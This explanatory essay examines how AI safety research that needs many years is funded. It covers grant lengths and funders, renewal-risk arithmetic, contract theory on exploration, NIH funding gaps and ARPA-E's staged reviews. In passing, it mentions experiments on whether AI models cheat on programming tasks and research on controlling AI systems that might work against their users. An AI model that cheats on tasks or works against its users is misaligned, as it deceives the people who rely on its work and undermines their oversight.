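# Funding AI safety research that takes longer than its grants

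## What long-horizon safety research is and how it is paid for

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its builders never intended. Much of it is alignment research. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines this as work on building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Other researchers look for ways to contain a system that misbehaves anyway, or study what goes on inside neural networks. Some safety researchers work at the companies that build AI. Many of the rest, in universities, charities and small institutes, depend on grants, and most grants in the field last between six months and three years.

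That is enough time for much of the work. A team can design, run and publish an experiment on whether a current model cheats on programming tasks within a year. Long-horizon research produces its main result only after several grant periods, often five years or more after the start. Agent foundations and shared interpretability software both fit that description, for nearly opposite reasons.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goals, reasoning and agency are, meant to hold for any capable AI and not just for this year's models. Familiar definitions fail in the cases where researchers need them. Textbook probability theory, for example, requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it already accepts. The 10^100th decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, so an ideal textbook reasoner is already certain of it, but no computer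 that anyone could build will ever work it out. A sensible machine would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, which is incoherent by the textbook's standard. So before anyone can prove that an AI's beliefs are trustworthy, researchers have to define good beliefs for a reasoner with limited computing time, try the definition on examples, find the case where it gives a silly answer, and start again. This can take years in which the visible output is discarded definitions, and the useful theorems come at the end, if at all. A reviewer who looks in after three years will find it hard to tell a programme that is two years from the right definition from one that will never reach it.

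Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It requires software that loads a model, records the numbers passing between its layers, lets the researcher change some of them, and reruns the model to see how the output changes. Such software is research infrastructure, a term that also covers the computing access, data and models that many groups rely on. The first version may take only months to write, and it is useful from the first day. But it stays useful only if somebody maintains it, because new models have different internal layouts, the code libraries it depends on change, users report errors, and old experiments stop running. The software's main result is the research that hundreds of other people do with it, which builds up over many grant periods.

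### How a grant works

The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched on 30 July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities, is a fairly typical case. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives the timetable. Applicants had six weeks to send in an expression of interest of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and dates, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI judged these on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical usefulness and the strength of the team. Those who passed had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of an assigned researcher, and UK AISI aimed to decide by 19 November. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

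The winner signs a funding agreement and is supposed to start within two weeks. Money then arrives monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, and a final report closes the project. The agreement binds the funders and the host institution, which is the university, company or charity that employs the research group and can close it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) records applicants' concern that starting two weeks after the decision leaves no time to hire, so recruitment takes up part of an already short project. UK AISI replied that applicants could build hiring time into their plans.

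Funding ends after the final report unless the funder agrees to a renewal, which pays for a further period of the same work. The funding cycle is the time between one funding decision and the next on the same work. Runway is how long a person or organisation can keep working on the money they already have. A funding gap is the time between the end of one grant and the start of the next. If a group on a 12-month grant asks for renewal at the end of month eight and waits five months for an answer, it has four months of runway and then a one-month funding gap with no income. Researchers on fixed-term contracts tend to leave during a gap, so even in a short one a group can lose the people who knew how its work was done.

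Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly named Open Philanthropy, finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a charity that hosts an open funding platform. It can also approve grants quickly. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking describes approving $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

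Grants also differ in how they restrict the grantee. A project grant pays for named work. General support goes to an organisation as a whole, which can spend it where needed, including on routine upkeep that project budgets don't cover. FAR.AI, a research charity that works on making AI systems robust, received $2.16 million of general support over three years in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024). Staged funding is promised in steps, and the funder releases each one only if the grantee meets a condition or passes a review. The Foresight Institute, a technology charity, offers multi-year grants and may pay for longer or larger projects in tranches, with the later ones contingent on progress, according to its *Secure AI Grant*. A grant can be both long and staged, such as a five-year grant with a review every year.

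### Sums and lengths in 2025 and 2026

University researchers mostly deal with funders through open calls, which offer short grants. AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, gives 12-month awards for work on interpretability, control and robustness, with new calls about every six months. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists "a durable research ecosystem" among the aims, which is slightly odd for a programme of one-year awards. The longest grants from open calls come from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and last up to three years. Its separate interpretability call has the same limit, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. Schmidt Sciences also joined Google DeepMind and others in a call on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with terms set out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent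 Safety*.

Established organisations receive larger grants, but not much longer ones. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, both received very large grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces new commitments from several funders but does not give their length. *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026) describes the fund with the longest horizon, a new one from the Berlin-based GTR foundation.

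| Recipient or programme | Who pays | Sum | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed grants for new projects and organisations | BlueDot Impact, a training charity | $20,000–$200,000 each | 6–12 months | Manifund |
| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | up to $1.5m each in the first cycle | 12 months | AI Forge |
| The Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners | £50,000–£1m each | 6–24 months recommended; 4–6 where UK AISI pays directly | UK AISI |
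| Multi-agent safety call | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1m | 1–2 years | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Interpretability call | Schmidt Sciences | $300,000–$1m each | 1–3 years | UC Santa Cruz |
| Science of Trustworthy AI call | Schmidt Sciences | up to $1m, or $1m–$5m and more | 1–3 years | Schmidt Sciences |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | over $70m | 2 years | Coefficient Giving |
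| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $68m | 3 years | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | several funders | over $30m | not announced | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (the whole fund) | Jan Beckers | €50m | 3–7 years | *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* |

No single grantee in the table has been promised more than three years of funding. The GTR figure is the life of a whole fund, and a researcher it supports may get one year or several. A grantee can also have received less money than the length of its grant implies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million, which suggests that the money comes in yearly instalments. Instalments count as staging only if they depend on a condition, and neither side mentions one.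 Some commitments outside the table are longer. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised UK research on the safety and security of AI agents computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years, but computing time can't be used to pay salaries. None of the grants in the table is an endowment, meaning invested capital that pays out a few per cent a year indefinitely.

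### Who the money comes from

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These figures are Coefficient Giving's own, while those for the other funders below come from Manifund and are partly best guesses.

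| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss charity | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |

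In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent almost six times as much as the next largest funder. Manifund counts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants differently, adding up two public grant lists to reach $409 million. On that count, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money from the bulletin's 13 funders in 2025 and should supply about 54 per cent in 2026. These shares are rough because funders also give to each other, so some dollars are counted twice.

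The fall to 54 per cent is partly diversification, but how much is uncertain, because the second-largest entry for 2026 is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had still not published a list of the AI safety grants behind it. Some of the funders also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's funds, and Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round; the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, until this year the fund's only backer. Governments are a more independent source. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to CAD 300 million to LawZero, the charity that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a safe form of advanced AI, according to *LawZero receives a commitment of up to $300M in joint funding* (2026). But that money is for a single organisation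 and does little for a small theory group looking for its next grant.

Funding for long-horizon work is concentrated, so one funder's change of mind can affect most of the field at once. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grantmaking writes that their own timelines have shortened. Timelines are a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI able to change the world on a civilisational scale, for instance by doubling the pace of science. The organisation now has a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across different dates. If that hedge shrank, a ten-year programme would have few other funders to turn to. Smaller funders can disappear altogether, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in August 2026.

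### When a short cycle does harm

A ten-year programme can run on two-year grants, and many people have worked for decades on funding that came two or three years at a time. Short grants harm long work only if renewal is uncertain, slow, or dependent on results that the work cannot yet show.

If a programme needs *n* renewals and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, it survives to the end with probability *p*^*n*. When renewal is certain, the length of the grant doesn't affect the programme's chance of survival. Ten years of work takes three renewals on three-year grants and nine on one-year grants. At *p* = 0.8, the programme survives 51 per cent of the time on three-year grants and 13 per cent on one-year grants. At *p* = 0.95, the figures are 86 and 63 per cent.

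This arithmetic overstates the advantage of long grants, because it gives a yearly decision the same chance of going wrong as a decision every three years. A funder that reviews a programme every year has learned less since its last review, so it should be less likely to change its mind each time. Suppose the yearly renewal rate is 93 per cent, which compounds to about 80 per cent over three years. Then nine yearly decisions leave the programme with about the same chance of still being funded, 51 per cent, as three decisions at 80. Short cycles are dangerous because each decision also depends on things unrelated to the research, such as a new programme officer, a tight budget that spring or a new theory of what matters. For example, when UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's first 60 awards, it promised that the next round would open "this summer". On the programme's website, *The Alignment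 Project*, the institute now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

Slow funding decisions are hardest on groups with the shortest grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Schmidt Sciences closed its trustworthy AI call on 17 May and promised decisions in the summer, but Manifund notes that it had announced no awards by 1 November. A group on a 12-month grant that expects a five-month wait has to apply in month seven, with only half a year of work to show, part of it spent on hiring. Some funders are faster. BlueDot Impact takes about five days to decide on its smallest grants, and Coefficient Giving has cut steps from its reviews. Groups that the fast funders favour largely no longer face long waits.

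Funders' requirements for results are a harder problem. UK AISI wanted proposals with "clear, tangible outputs" and a realistic path to them within the project's dates. Schmidt Sciences lists "we will explore…" among the vague phrases that sink an application. These are sensible rules for spending other people's money, and they don't exclude theory, since the 60 UK projects include mathematics and learning theory. But they favour theory that can promise a finished piece within two years, and early work in agent foundations is mostly exploring. Infrastructure runs into different rules. UK AISI asked for work that goes "beyond incremental improvements to existing work", and software maintenance consists largely of such improvements. It also excluded equipment whose main use comes after the project ends. All of these rules are for new applicants, and a funder may be more patient with a group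 it already knows. Epoch AI's new three-year grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. But Epoch AI's funder could always check its progress, because Epoch AI publishes data that anyone can look at every month.

People who accept that this mismatch exists still disagree about what to do, and their answers fall into roughly four views:

1. Funders should commit money for longer, because researchers take on harder problems and keep their teams together when they do not have to win their jobs back every year or two.
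2. Funders should pay in short stages and decide again at each one, because nobody can tell in advance which long programmes will work and the money may do more good elsewhere.
3. Funders should pay only for research that can make a difference before transformative AI arrives, because a result that comes afterwards comes too late to help.
4. Funders should start long programmes now and expect AI systems to finish them, because automated research could squeeze the later decades of work into a few years.

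## The case for long and steady funding

Calls for longer funding commitments predate AI safety research. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, called for a federal agency that would give science "stability of funds so that long-range programs may be undertaken". Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) quote this line in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* and measure how unsteady American research grants have been.

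Economists of innovation have since given reasons for the long, steady funding Bush wanted. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Pierre Azoulay told MIT News, after he and two colleagues found that biologists on the long, forgiving terms of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute wrote more highly cited papers than comparable biologists on ordinary grants. *To speed scientific progress do away with funding delays*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that agencies should fund more individuals and fewer fixed projects, because a scientist's most promising project may well change before a five-year grant runs out. In AI safety, the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the field is "likely underrating types of work that need five or more years" to pay off, including foundational research. Safety researchers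 who live on grants complain that people with good track records still reapply every year, and some have left grant-funded work because they wanted a job that would last.

### What researchers choose to work on

A researcher whose grant ends in two years needs results well before then, and so picks a project that can produce them in time. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) report in *NIH Peer Review* that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of the life sciences, put so much weight on preliminary results that applicants have often finished two of a proposal's three aims before they submit it. The grant then in effect rewards completed research, and the lab spends the money on starting its next project. An established lab can work this way for decades if its research divides into fundable pieces. A theorist who spends three years discarding definitions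 of good reasoning has no finished aims to put in the next proposal, and so has a reason to choose a smaller question.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, had already worked out the logic of that choice in a small mathematical model. An agent (here, a researcher) works for a principal (a funder) over two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. In each period the agent can idle, which succeeds with probability *p*₀, or use a known method, which succeeds with probability *p*₁. The agent can also try a new method whose chance of success nobody knows. Its expected chance is *q* at the start and rises to *q*ₛ if the agent tries it once and succeeds. Manso assumes that

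*q* < *p*₁ < *q*ₛ

so the new method is the worse bet at first, and becomes the better bet after one success. Exploring means trying the new method in the first period, keeping it after a success and going back to the known method after a failure.

In Manso's illustrative example, a known method succeeds with probability *p*₁ = 0.5. A new method succeeds with probability *q* = 0.3 at first, rising to *q*ₛ = 0.7 after a success. An agent who uses the known method twice can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 success. An agent who tries the new method first, and returns to the known one if it fails, can expect 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.86, so exploring isn't worth it over two periods. Over five periods it is, by 2.54 expected successes to 2.5, if the agent sticks with whichever method the first trial favoured, because the agent can use the result of that trial in four later periods instead of one.

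Now suppose that the funder sees only success or failure, not the method, and cannot pay less than zero. Working costs the agent effort worth 1 per period with either method, and idling costs nothing. An ordinary performance contract pays 4 for each success, which is just enough to make the known method as attractive as idling. Under that contract the cautious agent expects to earn 4 and the explorer 3.44, for the same effort, so the agent plays safe. Putting the same numbers into Manso's formulas gives the cheapest contract under which the agent will explore:

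| First period | Second period | Total pay, ordinary contract | Total pay, contract for exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 8 | 13.33 |
| Failure | Success | 4 | 4.67 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | 0.67 |
| Success | Failure | 4 | 0 |

In the last two rows, an agent who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The known method succeeds in the first period half the time and the new one only 30 per cent of the time, so a bonus for early success mostly rewards playing safe, while an early failure is weak evidence that the agent tried something new. Paying for failure alone would attract idlers, who fail most often. The large reward for two successes keeps them out because an idler seldom gets two.

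The big payment comes at the end, so the funder has to be able to promise it at the beginning. If the funder writes a new contract each period, neither kind of bonus works in the first period, because a bonus for success leads the agent to use the known method and a bonus for failure leads the agent to idle. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can never do as well as the best long one for exploration, though it does just as well for routine work. With the numbers above, short contracts can produce exploration only if the new method requires less than about 28 per cent of the effort of the known one.

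Some of this carries over to grants better than the rest. Manso's model shows how a funder can get exploration, but not whether it should want it. In the two-period example, the funder pays 4.67 for 0.86 expected successes when it could have paid 4 for 1. The threat of dismissal in the model also deters idling as well as exploring, so a funder whose main worry is idle grantees should keep it. Many people in agent foundations chose the subject because they would rather work on it than on anything else. The new method takes them little effort, so they need much less persuading, but they do need a salary. Manso also finds that exploration requires timely feedback, which is an argument for regular reviews, provided that a bad review doesn't end the funding.

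### What happens when the money stops

Biomedicine has the best measurements of funding gaps. The main NIH grant, the R01, usually runs for four or five years, and then the lab head can apply to renew it. Tham and colleagues looked only at R01s that NIH renewed. More than 20 per cent of these still had a gap of over 30 days before the new money arrived, partly because Congress often passes the budget late. Half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

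The researchers linked university payrolls to tax and census records and compared people in interrupted labs with people in labs whose renewal came on time. In labs with only one R01, an interruption made members 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent, more likely not to be working in the United States, and the difference lasted for at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs. Faculty, whose universities often keep paying them, showed no effect. About half of those who stopped working in the US appear to have left the country for good, and they were 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year. In labs with more than one R01, an interruption made no difference.

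Three points is not a large increase, about one extra departure for every four interruptions in a lab of eight people. Some of the other losses were only a matter of timing, since interrupted staff left universities sooner but the comparison group caught up within two years. However, the three points exclude anyone who moved to another laboratory or another American employer, and a group that loses its only expert on something is hurt even if the expert finds work elsewhere. One lab head described a technician who had found a new job by the time the renewal came through. Another worked under a union contract that required six months' warning to staff whenever the next grant was not yet secure. Under that rule, a safety group on a 12-month grant would have to warn its staff halfway through the grant if it had not yet secured the next one.

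A small safety group with one main funder is in much the same position as a lab with one R01, and its staff can often find better-paid work at an AI company.

Work also takes months to recover after late money arrives. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) tracked monthly spending in the same kind of lab. In labs with a single R01, spending began to fall three months before the old grant expired, dropped to 96 per cent below that of uninterrupted labs at its lowest, and caught up about nine months after expiry. A typical gap of three months therefore disrupted about a year of work. Spending on equipment and services recovered more slowly than spending on wages. Even without a gap, spending builds up through the first year of an R01 and tails off through the last, which leaves three steady years in a five-year grant. A two-year grant that followed the same pattern would have none.

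Tham's estimates of the effect on publications are too imprecise to show whether the labs produced less, so this is evidence of disruption but not yet of lost science. Disruption also affects fields differently. Agent foundations needs almost no equipment, but restarting the work takes time because researchers must recover an unfinished argument or teach it to a replacement. With shared interpretability software, a new maintainer must spend time learning someone else's code.

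### Time spent applying

Senior researchers write most of the applications, and a long programme can least spare their time. Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu ran Fast Grants, which gave quick money for Covid-19 research, and surveyed their recipients. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) reports that more than 55 per cent of respondents spent over a quarter of their working hours on grant applications, and that 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the Fast Grant. Because the respondents had just received money that was unusually easy to get, they may judge ordinary grants more harshly than the average researcher would.

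The burden of applying depends on the length of the grant and the odds of getting it. Suppose a good application takes a month to write and one in five succeeds, which is roughly the NIH rate. Each grant then takes five months of writing on average. That is 8 per cent of one person's time over a five-year grant, and 42 per cent over a one-year grant. AI safety funders ask for less, and UK AISI's first stage needed about 1,200 words, but applicants still have to win the money again every year or two, and reviewers have to read it all again.

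### The arithmetic of renewal

All of these costs fall on programmes that do get renewed. A long programme also runs the risk that at some point it won't be. A six-year programme has to get through two renewals on two-year grants and five on yearly grants, and the chances multiply. If the value of the work comes only at the end, the funder loses too, because it pays for years of research that never produce a result. Dividing the expected years of funding by the chance of finishing gives the price of one completed programme:

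| Chance of each renewal | Grants | Chance of finishing | Years of funding per finished programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | three of two years | 64% | 7.6 |
| 80% | six of one year | 33% | 11.3 |
| 90% | three of two years | 81% | 6.7 |
| 90% | six of one year | 59% | 7.9 |

With a guaranteed six-year grant, the figure would be 6. Yearly renewals would have to succeed about 91 per cent of the time to match two-year grants renewed 80 per cent of the time.

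### When reviewers are right to stop

The table models renewal as random. In practice, reviewers read the work, and some of the programmes they end should end, which frees the money for something better.

The case therefore depends on how reviewers treat sound programmes, meaning those that would deliver if funding continued. Suppose half of all programmes are sound and reviewers renew 80 per cent overall at the first review. If reviewers can't tell the two kinds apart, the figures in the table apply to both. If instead they renew 95 per cent of sound programmes and 65 per cent of unsound ones at each review, 90 per cent of sound six-year programmes finish on two-year grants and 77 per cent on yearly grants. Unsound programmes last the full six years 42 per cent of the time on two-year grants and 12 per cent on yearly grants. A funder could reasonably choose yearly grants, accepting the loss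 of 13 more in every hundred sound programmes to stop 30 more in every hundred unsound ones.

So people who want longer grants have to show that reviewers often stop sound work. If reviewers stop one sound programme in fifty at each renewal, yearly grants lose about 10 per cent of sound six-year programmes and two-year grants lose 4 per cent, a gap that hardly justifies a reform. If they stop one in five, the losses are 67 and 36 per cent.

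There is little evidence on how often reviewers reject work that should continue. Tham and colleagues put the success rate of R01 renewal applications at about 20 per cent in a given year. More than a fifth of labs eventually succeed, because lab heads can revise and resubmit, but at that rate reviewers surely turn away some work that should go on. A proposal that fails and then succeeds may have been misjudged the first time or improved by the second, and it is impossible to tell which from the records. The six lab heads they interviewed all found the scoring unpredictable. One said that some of their funded ideas were "sort of lousy" and some very good ones got nothing. But all six had been through a funding interruption and were judging their own proposals.

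The best-known case is Mario Capecchi's, which Azoulay and colleagues retell. In 1980 Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all the effort into it instead, had strong results within four years, and won a renewal in 1984 from reviewers who wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi won a Nobel Prize in 2007. The first reviewers had misjudged sound work, and a review after two years might have come too early to correct them. But people remember this story because it led to a Nobel Prize, and nobody has collected the cases in which a scientist ignored the same advice and the reviewers turned out to be right.

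Theory gives some support to the idea that even funders who reason well stop too soon. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) models a payer who can observe neither an agent's ability nor the agent's effort. The payer typically does best by making low-ability agents stop earlier than is efficient, because giving them a short, unattractive contract keeps high-ability agents from posing as low-ability ones. The model assumes a profit-seeking payer, and the early stopping affects low-ability agents, so the result applies only loosely to a charity deciding whether to keep funding a good theory group.

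The losses from funding gaps are harder to attribute to merit. Every lab that Tham and colleagues studied had passed its review, and some of its people left anyway. Many AI safety programmes may also end for reasons other than merit, because a funder that changes its priorities can drop a programme without anyone having judged the research to be bad. A funder can also recover more easily from renewing an unsound programme than from dropping a sound one. The first mistake wastes one more grant, and the funder can stop at the next review. It may discover the second only years later, when the postdocs have other jobs and there is no longer a group to fund.

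## The case for short grants with decision points

Funders who prefer short grants know they will sometimes drop a sound programme, and they accept this because they would otherwise have to fund every other programme to the end.

They think everything else makes up most of the field. AI safety is young, its researchers still disagree about which problems matter, and most of today's agendas will probably come to nothing. Methods also date quickly, because people build them for the systems that exist at the time. A ten-year grant signed in the autumn of 2016 would be running out about now, and its aims would predate the first GPT model. A good grantee would have changed course, but the funder could not have moved the money to another applicant, and there are usually other applicants. The Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten. Many of them were presumably weak, but funding a programme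 with fading prospects leaves less money for the best of them.

### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a programme costs $6 million, spread evenly over six years. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is sound, in which case its result is worth $15 million. Otherwise it is worth nothing. A funder that commits the whole sum can expect

0.3 × 15 − 6 = −$1.5 million

and should turn the programme down. Now let the funder review the work after two years, when it has spent $2 million, and suppose the review identifies the unsound programmes without error. A sound programme gains 15 − 6 = $9 million and an unsound one loses $2 million, so the funder can expect

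0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 2 = +$1.3 million.

The difference, $2.8 million, is the value of the option to stop: a 70 per cent chance of saving the last $4 million.

The option to stop early makes some long shots worth funding. At these prices, a six-year commitment is worth funding only if the programme has at least a 40 per cent chance of being sound, but with an accurate review at year two, 18 per cent is enough. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives a starker example from venture capital. A project costs $110 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose one in ten such projects would pass a test, and those that pass have a 10 per cent chance of success. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after its cost, so an investor should pay up to $89 for the test. Agent foundations is among the longest shots in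 AI safety, so a funder that could stop early might support more of it than one that had to commit for a decade.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Each time they stop a sound programme, the funder forgoes a $15 million result to save $4 million. If they wrongly stop a share *f* of sound programmes, the expected value is

1.3 − 3.3*f*

which reaches zero at about *f* = 0.39. Reviewers also let unsound programmes through, and if they do so for a share *g*, the funder loses a further 2.8*g*. When the two kinds of error are equally common, reviewers have to be right about 79 per cent of the time before the programme is worth starting. The reviewers imagined in the previous section, who renew 95 per cent of sound programmes and 65 per cent of unsound ones at each review, are not that good. They would lose the funder about $0.55 million on two-year grants and roughly break even on yearly ones, if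 one review cost nothing and a yearly look told them as much as a two-yearly one.

The option to stop is worth much less when the funder already has good reason to think a programme is sound. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, committing all the money at the start yields $6 million, and a perfect review adds only $0.8 million. A review that stops more than one in eleven sound programmes is then worse than no review. This fits the way funders already give short seed grants to newcomers and longer grants to groups with a track record.

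The dispute between long and short funding is largely about how well early results predict how valuable the research will turn out to be. People who think a competent reviewer can spot an unsound programme by year two should want decision points, while those who think the reviewer is mostly guessing should want long commitments or want the funder to leave the programme alone.

### Why funders find it hard to stop

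A funder that judges a programme's prospects accurately may still keep funding it. In the example, the programme needs a 40 per cent chance of being sound to justify the first payment. After two years only $4 million remains to be spent on the same $15 million result, so the required chance falls to 27 per cent, and after four years it is 13 per cent. A funder that takes each decision on its merits will therefore keep funding programmes whose chances are too low to have justified starting them.

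The economist János Kornai noticed something similar in socialist economies, where firms ran up losses because they knew the state would cover them. This is usually called the soft budget constraint. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains it without appealing to politics. In the paper's model, a bank lends one unit of money per period. A good project finishes in one period and a poor one needs two, and only the entrepreneur knows at the start which kind it is. When a poor project comes back unfinished, the first unit is already spent. Suppose that finishing it would return 1.5. The bank loses 0.5 in total if it lends again and 1 if it refuses, so it lends again. Entrepreneurs with poor projects can predict this, so they apply. They would not apply if they believed the bank would refuse the second loan.

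Dewatripont and Maskin find that splitting the money among lenders makes the threat believable. If the first bank has no money left, it must bring in a second bank. The second bank wants a share of the return and cannot observe how carefully the first has supervised the project. The first bank then keeps less of what its supervision earns, so it supervises less, and the return from finishing the project falls. If that return falls below 1, nobody will pay for the second period.

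AI safety looks more like the single bank, since one funder supplied most of the money in 2025. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the problem is worse when the lender cares about everybody's benefit as well as its own profit, as a charity roughly does. Written conditions on later payments, such as the Foresight Institute's or those on $52 million for the alignment organisation Resolution, help a little. But both sides can agree to relax a condition, and they will want to whenever finishing the project looks better than stopping it.

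The model fits safety research badly in one respect, because the threat to end funding deters only people who know that their project is poor and would regret having started it. Theorists mostly don't know whether their programme is sound, and they would have little reason to regret two years of paid work that they wanted to do anyway. The model then predicts that people with good projects and people with poor ones will both apply, however the lenders are organised. Staging would still save a safety funder money, but it probably wouldn't improve the pool of applicants much.

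### What ARPA-E's programme directors did

The most detailed records of a funder that repeatedly decides whether to continue its projects come from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy technology, which Congress modelled on DARPA. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017), programme directors, who are scientists and engineers on three-year terms, choose most of the projects and then manage them. The average award is $2.3 million, and most projects run for two or three years. Each quarter the team reports to its director, who rates the project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (it has missed a major milestone and may not recover). The director can then recommend increasing or cutting the funding, setting new milestones or ending the project.

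About 39 per cent of ARPA-E's projects had at least one red quarter, but the agency terminated only 25 early, which is 6 per cent of the 440 completed projects the committee uses as its base, or 11 per cent of the 234 it counts as complete elsewhere. The directors changed the plan far more often. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the average project gained $0.2 million and half a year. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out what it had learned, and then might lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone.

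Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's internal data and found that directors reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or money was cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size. They conclude that a funder can take more risk at the start if it manages projects actively afterwards. That seems plausible, though a budget cut can itself prevent a team from publishing. Goldstein, who has also studied the start-ups, rejects the assumption that high-risk projects do worse than safer public research and lose more public money in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study of start-ups left out those that grew from university research.

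Where a new programme officer inherits clear milestones, at least, turnover need not endanger long work, even if the officer has no attachment to a predecessor's choices. At ARPA-E, 70 per cent of projects changed programme director at least once. The National Academies committee found no link between such a change and early termination or a project's final rating, after allowing for the type of organisation and the project's initial size and length.

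ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, because Congress could cut the agency's budget to nothing in any year. A team that passes its quarterly review therefore keeps its funding without a new application or a gap, and avoids most of the disruption that Tham and colleagues measured in NIH labs. In 2018, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that projects were delayed and staffing became difficult because of uncertainty after the Department of Energy began checking ARPA-E's awards against the administration's priorities.

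Safety funders could copy the arrangement by reserving six years of money and holding a review each year. They could still stop a programme early, and grantees wouldn't have to reapply and wait for a new grant. However, funders couldn't spend the reserved money on anything else unless they stopped the programme.

### How well early judgement predicts later worth

We can't estimate *f* from ARPA-E's records, because nobody finished the 25 projects it stopped. The quarterly ratings do give some idea of how much a bad review means. After a red quarter, 34 per cent of projects had a better rating in the next one, and some recovered after several reds in a row and ran to full term. Stopping at the first red would have ended many projects that were about to improve. Nearly all the terminated projects were red when they ended, so the directors seem to have treated red as a reason to look more closely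 at a project.

Most other evidence concerns judgements made before the work starts. The economists Li and Agha studied nearly 30 years of NIH's main grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. But *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) cites a reanalysis of the same grants, which found that scores predicted results only among grants with the very best scores, and a separate study of one NIH institute, which found no association after allowing for grant size.

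Their own study compares ARPA-E's choices with those that reviewers' scores alone would have produced. For each programme, they ranked the proposals by average score and drew a line where the money would have run out. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded fell below it. Directors also favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when one reviewer was enthusiastic. On short-term measures, the funded projects below the line did as well on average as those above it. This suggests that someone who knows the subject can see things that an average score leaves out. The scores may still be useful, because the directors picked the most promising of the low scorers after reading the comments and the applicants' replies.

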